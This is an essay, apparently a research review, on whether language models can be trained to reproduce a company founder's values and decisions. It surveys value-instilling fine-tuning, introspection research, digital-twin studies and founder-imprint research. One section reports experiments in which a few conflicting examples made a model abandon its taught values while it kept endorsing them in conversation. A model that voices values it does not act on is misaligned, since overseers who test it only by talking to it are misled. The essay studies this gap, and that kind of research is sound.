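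Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than Llama 3.1-8B. They trained it on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, then on conversations in which Gemini showed those traits. The traits carried over to situations unlike the training, such as talking to a simulated client who became increasingly delusional. The conversations seem to have helped most, improving results on every safety test. The documents helped on most tests, but the team spent many weeks getting them to work at all. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them.

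The team suspects that a document works better if it also explains how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. Otherwise the model can learn to show a trait everywhere. One early set of examples was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, but the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Material about a founder could easily have this fault, because people collect stories in which the founder's best-known principle decided the matter. A model trained only on those stories might bring up loyalty to staff when the board asks about a printer contract.

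### When the decisions contradict the reasons

Baines and colleagues ran the experiment most like the founder's case. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. Some models learned from documents that clerks follow a Charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly. Others learned that clerks choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the Charter was also the cheapest, just as loyalty and thrift were both reasons to keep the staff.

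When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the largest model followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had learned about the Charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had learned about cost. They then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the version that had learned about the Charter followed it only 13% of the time, and the version that had learned about cost chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

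This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to instil a fixed set of values, but it may partly be a strength for someone modelling a real leader. The other 8,028 assignments contained no evidence about the motive, so the 164 that did should count for a lot, just as one decision about a foundry could outweigh ten refusals of layoffs. If a founder wrote about loyalty for forty years but chose profit whenever the two conflicted, a good model should learn from the choices.

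A few decisions can conflict with a leader's values for reasons the record doesn't show. In an archive of 300 decisions, 2% is only six. If the bank forced the founder to make those six, a model could drop a value the founder held. The board might not notice this by talking to the model. In ordinary conversation, the Charter model that had started choosing cheap crews still endorsed the Charter about as often as before. The board would have to check what the model recommends in invented dilemmas.

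A leader's writings may also help a model follow principles that the leader never had to apply. In another version of the experiment, the demonstrations followed the Charter throughout but required only five of its seven clauses. Learning about the Charter from documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%, but both models still broke those clauses often. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples in the documents with general descriptions, so a model may learn less from a speech praising a principle than from an account of someone applying it.

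### Do people know why they decided?

All this assumes that the stated reason is the real one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report accurately what influenced their decisions. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly.

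On their account, people explain their own decisions by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. They also asked students to read a distressing passage from a novel. Of those whose version included a description of a baby's messy crib, 86% said it had made the passage more powerful, although leaving it out made no measurable difference. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. If a founder explains decisions this way, the explanations may add little to a model that can already produce plausible reasons for keeping staff through a recession.

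People will even explain choices they did not make. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option someone picked for the one they rejected, and many people don't notice. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the reasons people gave after a swap with the reasons they gave for their real choices, and found very few differences. A fluent and specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person is right about what caused their choice.

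*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection confuse the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe in themselves, with the causes of that process. A shopper in the stocking study could correctly report what she thought about the stockings without knowing that their position had affected her thoughts. This argument defends introspection but is less help to a builder, who needs to know what would have changed the founder's decision. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also expected people to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, which may often be true of a business decision that took months.

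The best recent evidence is more favourable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation, calculated for each person and then averaged, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accurate guesses, so they seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen.

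Participants explained their choices about homes and films immediately and did not have to justify them to shareholders. The researchers could check these explanations because they had varied the nine features across many choices. A leader's record rarely varies that much, so the leader's own explanation is more valuable but harder to verify.

### Finding reasons worth teaching

Leaders may know why they did something and still give another reason in public. Letters to shareholders, speeches and memoirs are all meant to persuade an audience. A model trained on them learns to predict the stated reasons whether or not they are sincere.

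The training won't show that a reason is false either, because the ten refusals fit both motives, just as the cheese conversations fitted both explanations. A false reason could do more harm than no reason, because without one the model might be less certain.

Private documents that the founder wrote for a practical purpose before the decision deserve the most trust, because the founder had less time to invent a flattering story. If the founder never had to choose between loyalty and thrift in a past decision, the builder could train one model on each motive, then show the board where the two models' advice differs.

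An interviewer can ask a living leader for reasons, but asking may change the leader's answers. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) warn that thinking about reasons can change people's attitudes, sometimes for the worse, and that people often weigh things sensibly without knowing how they do it. The interviewer could reduce this problem by presenting a new case and recording the leader's decision before asking for the reasons.

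The amount of text is another obstacle. In their larger test, Li and colleagues used roughly 30 million words (41 million tokens) to explain the spec, about fifteen times what Adam Dorrell used for his digital double. A builder copying the method would have to generate most of the documents from a summary of the leader's values. Someone would have to write that summary and decide what to do when a letter from 1960 contradicted one from 1985. The model would then learn the builder's interpretation of the leader, which would be far more consistent than any real person's papers.

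None of these experiments taught a model the values of a real person. Researchers wrote the values, made the documents agree with them and knew the right answer in every test. Most of the documents also described how the model, or AI systems like it, should behave, whereas a founder's papers describe someone other than the model. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on its constitution, Claude answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". A board might find a similar gap between the model's answers about what the founder would have done and its answers about what the company should do.

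## How well do models predict one particular person's decisions?

Decades before language models existed, researchers were comparing models with the people they imitated. These early models were short equations, and some made better decisions than the experts they copied. Language models built from interviews and questionnaires sound much more like the person they imitate, but most have had trouble predicting where that person differs from everyone else. A model of a founder has to predict those differences well, because a board could find out what most executives would do without it.

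### Equations that beat their experts

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Edward Bowman fitted equations to managers' past decisions about how much to produce and how many people to employ. Each equation gave the choice the managers usually made in a given situation. In most of the companies he examined, following the equation would have cost less than the managers' actual decisions. Bowman thought that experienced managers respond sensibly on average but overreact to recent events. The equation keeps the average response without the overreactions.

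Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a similar pattern among 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. The gain was small, but most of the psychologists did worse than their own equation.

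The lens model equation, a standard tool in research on judgement, shows how this can happen:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e.$$

The two $r$ values are the correlations of the judge's and the model's predictions with the true outcome. $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts that outcome. $G$ measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge sticks to that weighting. $C$ is positive if the judge tends to be right when departing from that weighting.

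Suppose $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are all 0.8. If $C$ is zero, the judge's correlation with the outcome is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, while the model's is $0.8^2$, or 0.64. The judge does better than the model only if $C$ is above about 0.36, and $C$ rarely seems to be that high in practice. Kaufmann and Wittmann's (2016) meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that equations fitted to judges were generally more accurate than the judges, with no clear sign that this depended on the judges' expertise.

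However, an equation can improve on a judge without capturing much that is distinctive about them. Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, assigned random weights to the test scores in Goldberg's data, keeping only the correct direction for each. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, almost the same as for the equations fitted to the psychologists' judgments.

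Bowman and Goldberg could also compare decisions with costs or diagnoses. No such check exists for whether a decision served a founder's values, so removing inconsistency is an improvement only if the founder's departures from habit were mistakes. An equation fitted to the machine-tool founder's ten refusals and one foundry closure would mostly average out the closure, even though the closure reveals more about the founder's motive than the refusals do.

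Paul Meehl described another limit in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still trust the equation, because the injury decides whether he goes, yet it is so rare that the equation's data may contain no example of one. Automation poses the same problem for an equation fitted to the founder's ten refusals.

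Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule an equation tend to find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the equation. Unlike an equation, a language model can read about a broken leg and recognise that it matters. But to respond as the founder would have, it also has to know how this founder's response would differ from other people's.

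### From interviews to digital twins

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to answer as that person would. The best-known early success came from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. In the paper's first version, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

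The 2026 revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, adds comparisons that make this kind of figure easier to interpret:

| How the answer was predicted | Exact matches on the survey |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

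Always giving the most common answer is about 75% as accurate as asking the same person again, so a twin that scores 85% on this scale is less impressive than it sounds. But the twin with the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, which is a real success at telling people apart.

The twins did worse at predicting what participants did in five economic games with real payments, where they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using demographic facts alone gave 0.27, so the interviews did not help. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how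 they act on them when something is at stake.

A larger test came from Columbia University. Toubia, Gui and colleagues collected 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and much else (*Database Report*, 2025). Peng, Gui and colleagues then built digital twins from these answers and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, 2025). The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share a particular article.

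The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, where 100% is an exact match and 0% is the largest possible miss. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model told nothing about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own answers, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged only 0.197. It would be 1 if the twins put everyone in the right order with the right spacing, and around 0 if they could not tell people apart.

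The detailed information raised this correlation even though it barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. The twins achieved their correlation without any answers from participants in a new study, while conventional machine learning would have needed answers from about 180 of them to match it.

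The final version, published in *Science Advances*, reports similar results. According to Scimex, the twins' answers correlated more strongly with people's answers than demographic personas' answers did, but the correlations were modest.

### Separating the person from the question

Splitting an answer into parts makes the difference between accuracy and correlation clearer. Suppose executives in a survey rate how willing they would be to borrow for a new factory, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 60, but one founder answers 20 in March and 30 in April.

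The average of 60 is the item mean. The founder's deviations from it are −40 and −30, so a simple estimate of his stable deviation is −35. The remaining 5 points in each direction are noise, which might come from his mood or from how he happened to read the question. Now suppose he also tends to answer 5 points below average on every question, perhaps because he avoids high numbers. That leaves −30 as his particular view of borrowing. His answer in March is then

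$$20 = 60 - 5 - 30 - 5,$$

where the four terms are the item mean, his general tendency, his view of borrowing and the noise.

A model that predicts 55 captures his general tendency but not his view of borrowing. It can still score well on average across many people. If the item mean is 60 and executives typically differ from it by 20 points, answering 60 for every executive will be 80% accurate without using any information about them as individuals.

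*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applied this method to four public datasets, including the mega-study and the Columbia group's original data. In all four, predicting the item mean for everybody was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The item means came from other participants' answers, which the language models did not have. Still, the models' high accuracy scores were not evidence that they captured anything about individuals.

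The Columbia participants had answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable views from noise. They estimated how much of each a twin could predict, and compared that with how much the person's own earlier answer to the same question could predict. The twin never saw that earlier answer.

| Part of the deviation from the item mean | Share of variation | Predicted by the twin | Predicted by the person's earlier answer |
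|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| View of the particular question | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | none | none |

More than half of the differences between people reflected stable views on particular questions, and the twin recovered about a tenth of that portion. People's own earlier answers recovered far more, so at least some of what the twin missed was predictable.

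Predictions improved when the model had more information about the person, but they remained weak. In the mega-study, the share of variation in people's deviations that the model explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the same record. Part of the problem was how the models used the information. A simple statistical model, trained on the same records and on other participants' answers to the question, explained 9%. In the original Columbia data, it explained about 15%, compared with 5% for the twin. However, that method only works when many other people have answered the same question, and few people have faced the decisions in a founder's archive.

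### Why training on people's answers can make things worse

Fine-tuning reduced how much the model captured about individuals in both Columbia datasets. In the mega-study, the question-specific views that the model recovered accounted for 4.3% of the variation before fine-tuning and 1.7% after. In the original data, they fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning did make the model's answers in the mega-study more varied, raising their spread from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model became worse at predicting which person differed in which direction.

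Park and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on their interviews and surveys. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the best result from Claude Opus 5.5, probably because the training data included other participants' answers to the test questions. Ahn and colleagues examined another dataset that supports this explanation. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of people's deviations in the 170 studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. A model without this training explained 1.8% in the new studies.

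These researchers all trained their models on answers from many people, then predicted each person's answers from a description of that person. None fine-tuned a model on one person's decisions alone, as someone building a model of a founder might. The results still suggest that a fine-tuned model can do well on questions like those in its training data and poorly on new kinds of questions, which are mostly what the board will want to ask.

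### Why some opinions are easier to predict

Language models predict some of a person's views much better than others. The original Columbia survey asked participants how strongly they supported each of ten policies. The twin recovered question-specific views that accounted for 13.4% of the variation in answers to these questions, compared with 0.4% for 29 questions outside the policy task. The stable views it could have recovered accounted for 56% of the variation on the policy questions and 50% on the others. The twin therefore recovered about a quarter of people's particular views about policies and almost none of their particular views on the other questions.

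This seems to conflict with the mega-study, where correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others, perhaps because the two results concern different kinds of question. Someone's party and ideology, which the twins had been told, predict well whether that person supports a policy, but may predict less well how they react to an unfamiliar political situation. One study, for example, asked people what they thought of someone who donates to both parties. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations when a question made one answer look more socially acceptable, which political questions often do. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the two use different measures, so the disagreement may have other causes.

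If the explanation is right, a founder's model might predict fairly well whether the founder would have supported a tax cut, but not whether the founder would have closed one factory to save another.

The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied what they told each digital twin about the person it imitated, then gave it a personality questionnaire. A selection of facts closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographics alone did worse. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A builder who has two million words from a founder may therefore gain little from another million unless they cover something new.

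### People who are far from average

Digital twins seem to have particular trouble with unusual people, and many founders are unusual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as each person. They then compared the models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the scores from the people's own questionnaires.

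For openness to new experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from the scores of the general population. Its error was only 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most participants were quite open, so a model that rated everyone as open would look accurate overall. Even two small open models given no posts had an average error of just 0.47.

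The posts helped in some cases, such as GPT-4's estimates of agreeableness, but not consistently. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's true personality scores instead of the posts, it could usually turn them into suitable answers, so its main difficulty may have been working out personality from writing. All four models in the study are old, and half the users had written fewer than about 870 words, so newer models with a founder's full archive might do much better. The test still shows that an average score can hide failures on the people a builder cares about.

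The same weakness appears in a setting closer to business. For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers in depth about how they work and built an agent from each interview. They then asked the workers and the agents to evaluate ideas for new AI products. As a group, the agents gave a realistic range of opinions, but they failed to match the individual workers they were built from.

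### What a fair test would need

A company that wants to know how well its model predicts the founder should first find out what other people would have done. It could give the same cases to a group of experienced executives and use their average decision as the item mean. If the model only predicts that average, the company could have got the same predictions from the executives. For past decisions, the company can use what competitors did instead. The machine-tool founder's rivals laid off workers in all ten recessions, so a model that predicts "keep everyone" has learned something about this founder in particular.

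The company also needs to know how consistent the founder is. A living founder can decide some of the cases again after a few weeks, without looking at the earlier answers. The model's score then makes sense in relation to both comparisons:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{model's accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the average answer}}{\text{founder's own consistency} - \text{accuracy of the average answer}}.$$

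A score of 0 means the model is no better than the average answer, and 1 means it predicts the founder as well as the founder's own earlier decisions do. The formula gives about 0.67 for the best-informed Claude twins on the General Social Survey, if the most common answer is used as the average. For the original Columbia twins, using the accuracies that Ahn and colleagues calculated, it gives (72.65 − 75.56) / (81.63 − 75.56), or about −0.48. Yet Toubia and colleagues had considered their initial results promising because the same twins were nearly 90% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

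A model could in principle score above 1. In the Columbia data, 61% of the variation in people's deviations was stable. A person's earlier answer is itself noisy, so it can explain only about 0.61 × 0.61, or 37%, of the variation in a later one. A model that captured the person's stable views perfectly would explain the full 61%. Bowman's equations could improve on his managers for much the same reason, but no digital twin has come close to scoring above 1.

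A model can score well on accuracy by staying near the average, so the company should also check whether it predicts the direction and size of the founder's deviations from other executives. Suppose the model explains 5% of the variation in those deviations, about as much as the Columbia twins did. The company would need around 150 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a model with no information about the founder, at the usual standard of statistical significance.

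The test cases also have to be unfamiliar. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey, then tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the mega-study. The twins may have been better, since the researchers used newer models and compared several ways of building them. But it's also easier to predict answers about someone's work and household from other answers about the same subjects. The mega-study asked about things its participants' records didn't cover.

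Famous test cases can be misleading too. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins, like people, tend to accept whichever option is already selected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The models had probably read about the classic experiment, and a model tested on a founder's famous decisions may likewise have read about them. Cases that the founder decided in private, or new ones written for the test, are much safer. Some of the new cases should set the founder's possible motives against each other, so that the test covers more than the founder's habits.

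### Would decades of decisions make a difference?

The people in these studies are very different from a leader with a long career. The Columbia participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned $37 for four sessions totaling about two and a half hours, and most of their choices had no consequences. A founder's archive may cover forty years of decisions that put real money and jobs at risk. It can also contain many decisions of the same kind, and people's earlier answers to the same question were by far the best predictor of their later ones. A model trained on a founder's archive could therefore predict routine decisions much better than the digital twins did.

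In other ways, the founder's record is worse than a questionnaire. Thousands of people answered the same survey questions, so researchers could calculate an average and see how each person differed from it. Nobody else faces a founder's decisions in quite the same form, so it is hard to tell what was distinctive about the founder's choices. Founders also rarely face an identical decision twice, which makes it hard to tell whether a choice reflected a stable view or a bad day. Lawyers, lenders and colleagues shape many of the decisions attributed to the founder.

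Chess better shows what a model can achieve with a large, clean record. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2022) started with Maia, a model trained to predict the moves of ordinary human players, and fine-tuned copies of it on the games of individuals who had each played thousands online. The personal models predicted their player's moves a few percentage points more accurately than the general model did. Most of the predictive power still came from what people of similar strength tend to play, which is the chess equivalent of the item mean.

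Small differences of this kind can still identify a person when there are enough decisions, because people have a consistent personal style of deciding that a model can learn. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a different model to recognise players from their moves. Given 100 games by each candidate, it picked the right player from thousands 98% of the time.

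The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle to repeating this with a founder. The early personal models needed about 5,000 games, or 200,000 decisions at 40 moves per game. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang et al., 2025) reduced the requirement to around 20 games, or some 800 decisions, which is closer to what a company archive might hold. But its method starts from what the model has learned about other individual players, each of whom left a long record of decisions made under identical rules. No comparable collection exists for chief executives, so a builder who tried the same shortcut would have to start from what a language model has learned about executives in general.

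Chess also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out what a person wants, because nearly all the players in the data want to win. The personal models only have to learn how each player tries to do it. If one of those players played a six-year-old and wanted the child to enjoy the game, a model trained on the player's serious games would probably still play for checkmate.

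## Do founders' values survive in the companies they leave?

Companies that have lost their founders are the nearest thing to a real test of whether a leader's values can outlast the leader, although in these companies people rather than software carried the values forward. Researchers look for a founder imprint, a lasting feature of an organisation that traces back to its founder or founding conditions.

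There is good evidence that something lasts from a company's founding, but it is much harder to tell whether it is what the founder cared about. An imprint may be a value, but it may also be a policy, a way of talking or a trace of the year the company began. The machine-tool company could still refuse layoffs thirty years after its founder's death without anyone there knowing whether the founder had refused them out of loyalty or thrift.

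### Companies stay different from one another

*Set in Stone* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the culture of 6,917 companies listed in the United States between 2002 and 2021, using transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. A dictionary built partly by machine learning linked words to five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. A company scored higher on a value in a given year if its question-and-answer sessions used more of the words linked to that value, and its culture score was the sum of the five scores.

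The researchers sorted the companies into four groups each year and followed each group for a decade. At the start, the top group averaged 23.0 and the bottom group 8.8. Ten years later, the averages were 20.1 and 12.0, so 57% of the original gap remained.

They then asked what the differences depended on, using a formula of this kind:

$$C_{it} = \mu_i + \kappa_{c} + \lambda_t + \beta X_{it} + e_{it}.$$

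$C_{it}$ is the score of company $i$ in year $t$. The formula gives each company its own constant $\mu_i$, each chief executive a constant $\kappa_c$ and each year a constant $\lambda_t$. $X_{it}$ covers measurable features such as size and debt, and $e_{it}$ is the remainder. Of the variation the formula could explain, the company constants accounted for 86% and the chief executive constants for 13%. The paper's abstract summarizes this as stable differences between companies explaining over 80% of the variation.

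Knowing which company it is therefore helps far more in guessing its score than knowing the year or who is in charge. The whole formula explained about 75% of the variation, and the company constants accounted for 86% of that, or roughly 65% of the total. That share doesn't measure the founder's influence alone, because the constants also absorb anything else about a company that stays the same for twenty years, including its industry. In a version without company or CEO constants, industry alone explained about 20% of the total.

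A company's effect is also hard to separate from its chief executive's when many companies had only one chief executive in the period. Company constants alone explained 61% of the variation, and CEO constants alone explained 60%. To separate the two effects, Li, Liu and colleagues looked at 122 companies linked by 117 people who had run more than one of them. Among these companies, company constants accounted for 95% of the explained variation and CEO constants for 1%.

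### How much goes back to the beginning?

Earnings-call scores start in 2002, after most of the companies were founded, so the researchers treated a company's score when it went public as its initial culture. By then, half the companies were at least nine years old. Among 1,236 companies that went public in 2002 or later, a score one standard deviation higher at listing was associated with a score 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years.

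They also estimated how fast this influence fades. In their simplest version, the effect of the initial score after $A$ years is

$$\gamma_1 - \gamma_2 \ln A,$$

with $\gamma_1 = 0.781$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.078$. It falls to half its starting value when $\ln A = 0.781 / (2 \times 0.078)$, or about 5, which makes $A$ about 150 years. When the researchers left out the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, the two numbers became 0.821 and 0.113. The same calculation then gives about 38 years. Nobody should take either figure literally, since the data cover only two decades, but the difference suggests that some of the apparent permanence came from founders who were still there.

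Some of a company's initial culture seems to come from its founder. Culture scores were higher when the founder's surname pointed to ancestors from a country where people tend to dislike uncertainty, such as Germany, and when the founder was born in a racially diverse county. They were lower when the founder had started work during a recession. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that these effects are probably causal, because companies choose their executives but not their founders. Even so, the founders' backgrounds and the companies' own features together explained only 13–18% of the variation in initial culture. Nobody asked the founders what they were trying to protect, so these results link culture to founders' backgrounds rather than directly to their values.

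A company can also keep a culture that its founder didn't want. A year after succeeding Travis Kalanick as Uber's CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi admitted that changing the company's aggressive culture was taking longer than he had hoped. That culture may have been a side effect of how Kalanick pursued growth, not something he would have asked a successor to preserve.

The scores measure how people talk, so they could not reveal such a difference. Executives at the machine-tool company might replace a ban on layoffs with generous severance pay but mention respect and teamwork as often as before. Their score would stay the same, even though a loyal founder would be appalled by the new policy.

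### How a culture outlasts its members

*Set in Stone* examines three ways a company's culture could survive even though everyone in it eventually leaves. Companies may hire people who already fit, people who don't fit may leave sooner, and those who stay may absorb the workplace's norms.

The evidence for selection comes from 2,942 changes of chief executive. The researchers again used surnames to estimate each executive's attitude to uncertainty, and found that companies with high culture scores tended to appoint people from more uncertainty-averse backgrounds. The pattern is weak, explaining less than 1% of the differences among incoming chief executives.

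To study attrition, they looked at successions that followed a death, an illness or a retirement. The further a successor's surname score was from the predecessor's, the more likely the successor was to leave within three years. When they divided the scores into quarters, each quarter of distance added about two percentage points to the chance of leaving. They also estimated the values of 1.8 million immigrant employees from surveys in the countries where the employees had studied. Those whose values better matched their company's were less likely to leave.

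Norms are harder to observe, so the researchers followed executives who moved to run another company. When an executive came from a company with a strong culture, the new company's product-quality ratings and research spending tended to rise afterward. The executives had apparently brought some of that culture with them.

None of these mechanisms depends on what the founder wanted. A board that hires people who resemble its current managers will preserve those managers' traits, including any that emerged after the founder left.

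Two laboratory studies isolate the effect of norms. Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, seated small groups in a dark room and asked them to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light appears to drift in complete darkness. People judging alone estimated about 4 inches. In the experimental groups, the first members included confederates of the researchers, who said 15 or 16 inches, and the newcomers beside them gave much higher estimates than people judging alone.

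After every 30 judgements, one member left and a new one arrived, until all the confederates had gone. The inflated estimates lingered for another four or five of these generations, by which time the groups were giving much the same answers as people who had never met a confederate. Without anyone arguing against it, the tradition gradually faded as each newcomer compromised a little between what the others said and what they saw for themselves.

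Losses compound along such a chain. If an exaggeration starts at 12 inches and each generation passes on 60% of what it received, less than one inch remains after five generations. If each passes on 90%, about seven inches remain.

*The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Lynne Zucker, 1977) describes a way to slow the decay. Using the same illusion, Zucker told some people that they were doing a task with another person, and others that they belonged to an organisation whose members came and went. In a third version, the experienced member also held an office, with the title "Light Operator". Newcomers adopted the inflated estimates most faithfully when there was an office and least faithfully when there was no organisation at all. People in the more formal settings also kept to those estimates more firmly when someone later tried to change them.

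A job title made people in a dark room pass on a false belief about a light more faithfully, so a tradition's survival doesn't show that it was right. Toridoll calls its founder's model "President AI", which may have some of the same effect. Employees might defer to the title even when the model misrepresents the founder's views. But bad estimates eventually cost a company money, which gives it a check that the people in the dark room lacked.

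### The founder's rules for employing people

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies came closer to founders' values. Its interviewers asked a founder of each company whether they had had an organisational model in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one in mind now. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) used the interviews from 156 technology companies in Silicon Valley, none more than ten years old when the project chose them.

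The answers differed in what would tie employees to the company, whom it would hire and what would keep the work on course. Five combinations were especially common or coherent:

| Model | What ties employees to the company | Whom it hires | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills needed now | Colleagues and shared culture |
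| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit in | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills needed now | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills needed now | Direct supervision |

Almost half the founders described some other mixture. A founder with the commitment model sounds most like the loyal version of the machine-tool founder.

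Many of these models did not last long. In 40% of the companies, the chief executive's model was in a different category from the founder's. The paper also gives a figure of 49%, which probably includes changes from one unusual mixture to another. Seven of the eleven companies that began with the commitment model still had it. A company's culture score could therefore barely move in twenty years even if the way it treats its staff changed a good deal, though these companies were much younger than most of those in *Set in Stone*.

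Hannan and colleagues followed the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 with enough information, 28 failed. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the risk of failure at any given time, whether or not an outsider had become chief executive. Hiring an outside chief executive while keeping the model had no appreciable effect on that risk. A founder's departure from the top job also did no harm to the company, once the researchers accounted for changes to the model. Among the 42 companies that went public during the study, those that had changed the model without hiring an outsider grew in value about 5% more slowly each month.

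These results come from small numbers of companies, and only 18 had hired an outsider without changing the model. They also rely on founders' memories of plans made years earlier. Some companies may have changed their model because they were already likely to fail. Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Hannan as saying that companies often made such changes to cut costs. The association remained after the researchers allowed for revenue, industry and market conditions, but a company's private troubles don't always appear in those figures.

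If the effect is real, it is a reason to keep a company's model stable more than a reason to follow the founder. Hannan and colleagues think that changing the model hurts because it breaks the understanding on which people joined, and earlier work on the same companies had linked such changes to staff leaving. They looked for particular changes that reliably helped and found almost none. So a board that dropped the machine-tool company's ban on layoffs might do the company serious harm, even if the founder would have agreed to the change. The employees' expectations give the board a reason to keep the policy, and that reason would be just as strong if the founder's motives had been purely financial.

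### When a founder dies suddenly

Founders often leave for reasons that also affect what the company does next, such as a quarrel with investors over strategy. In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024), Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim avoided much of this problem by studying founders who died prematurely. They used US Census records from 1990 to 2015 on about 33,000 start-ups and compared companies that had lost a founder with similar ones that had not. They counted a company as changed if it moved to a different industry or location.

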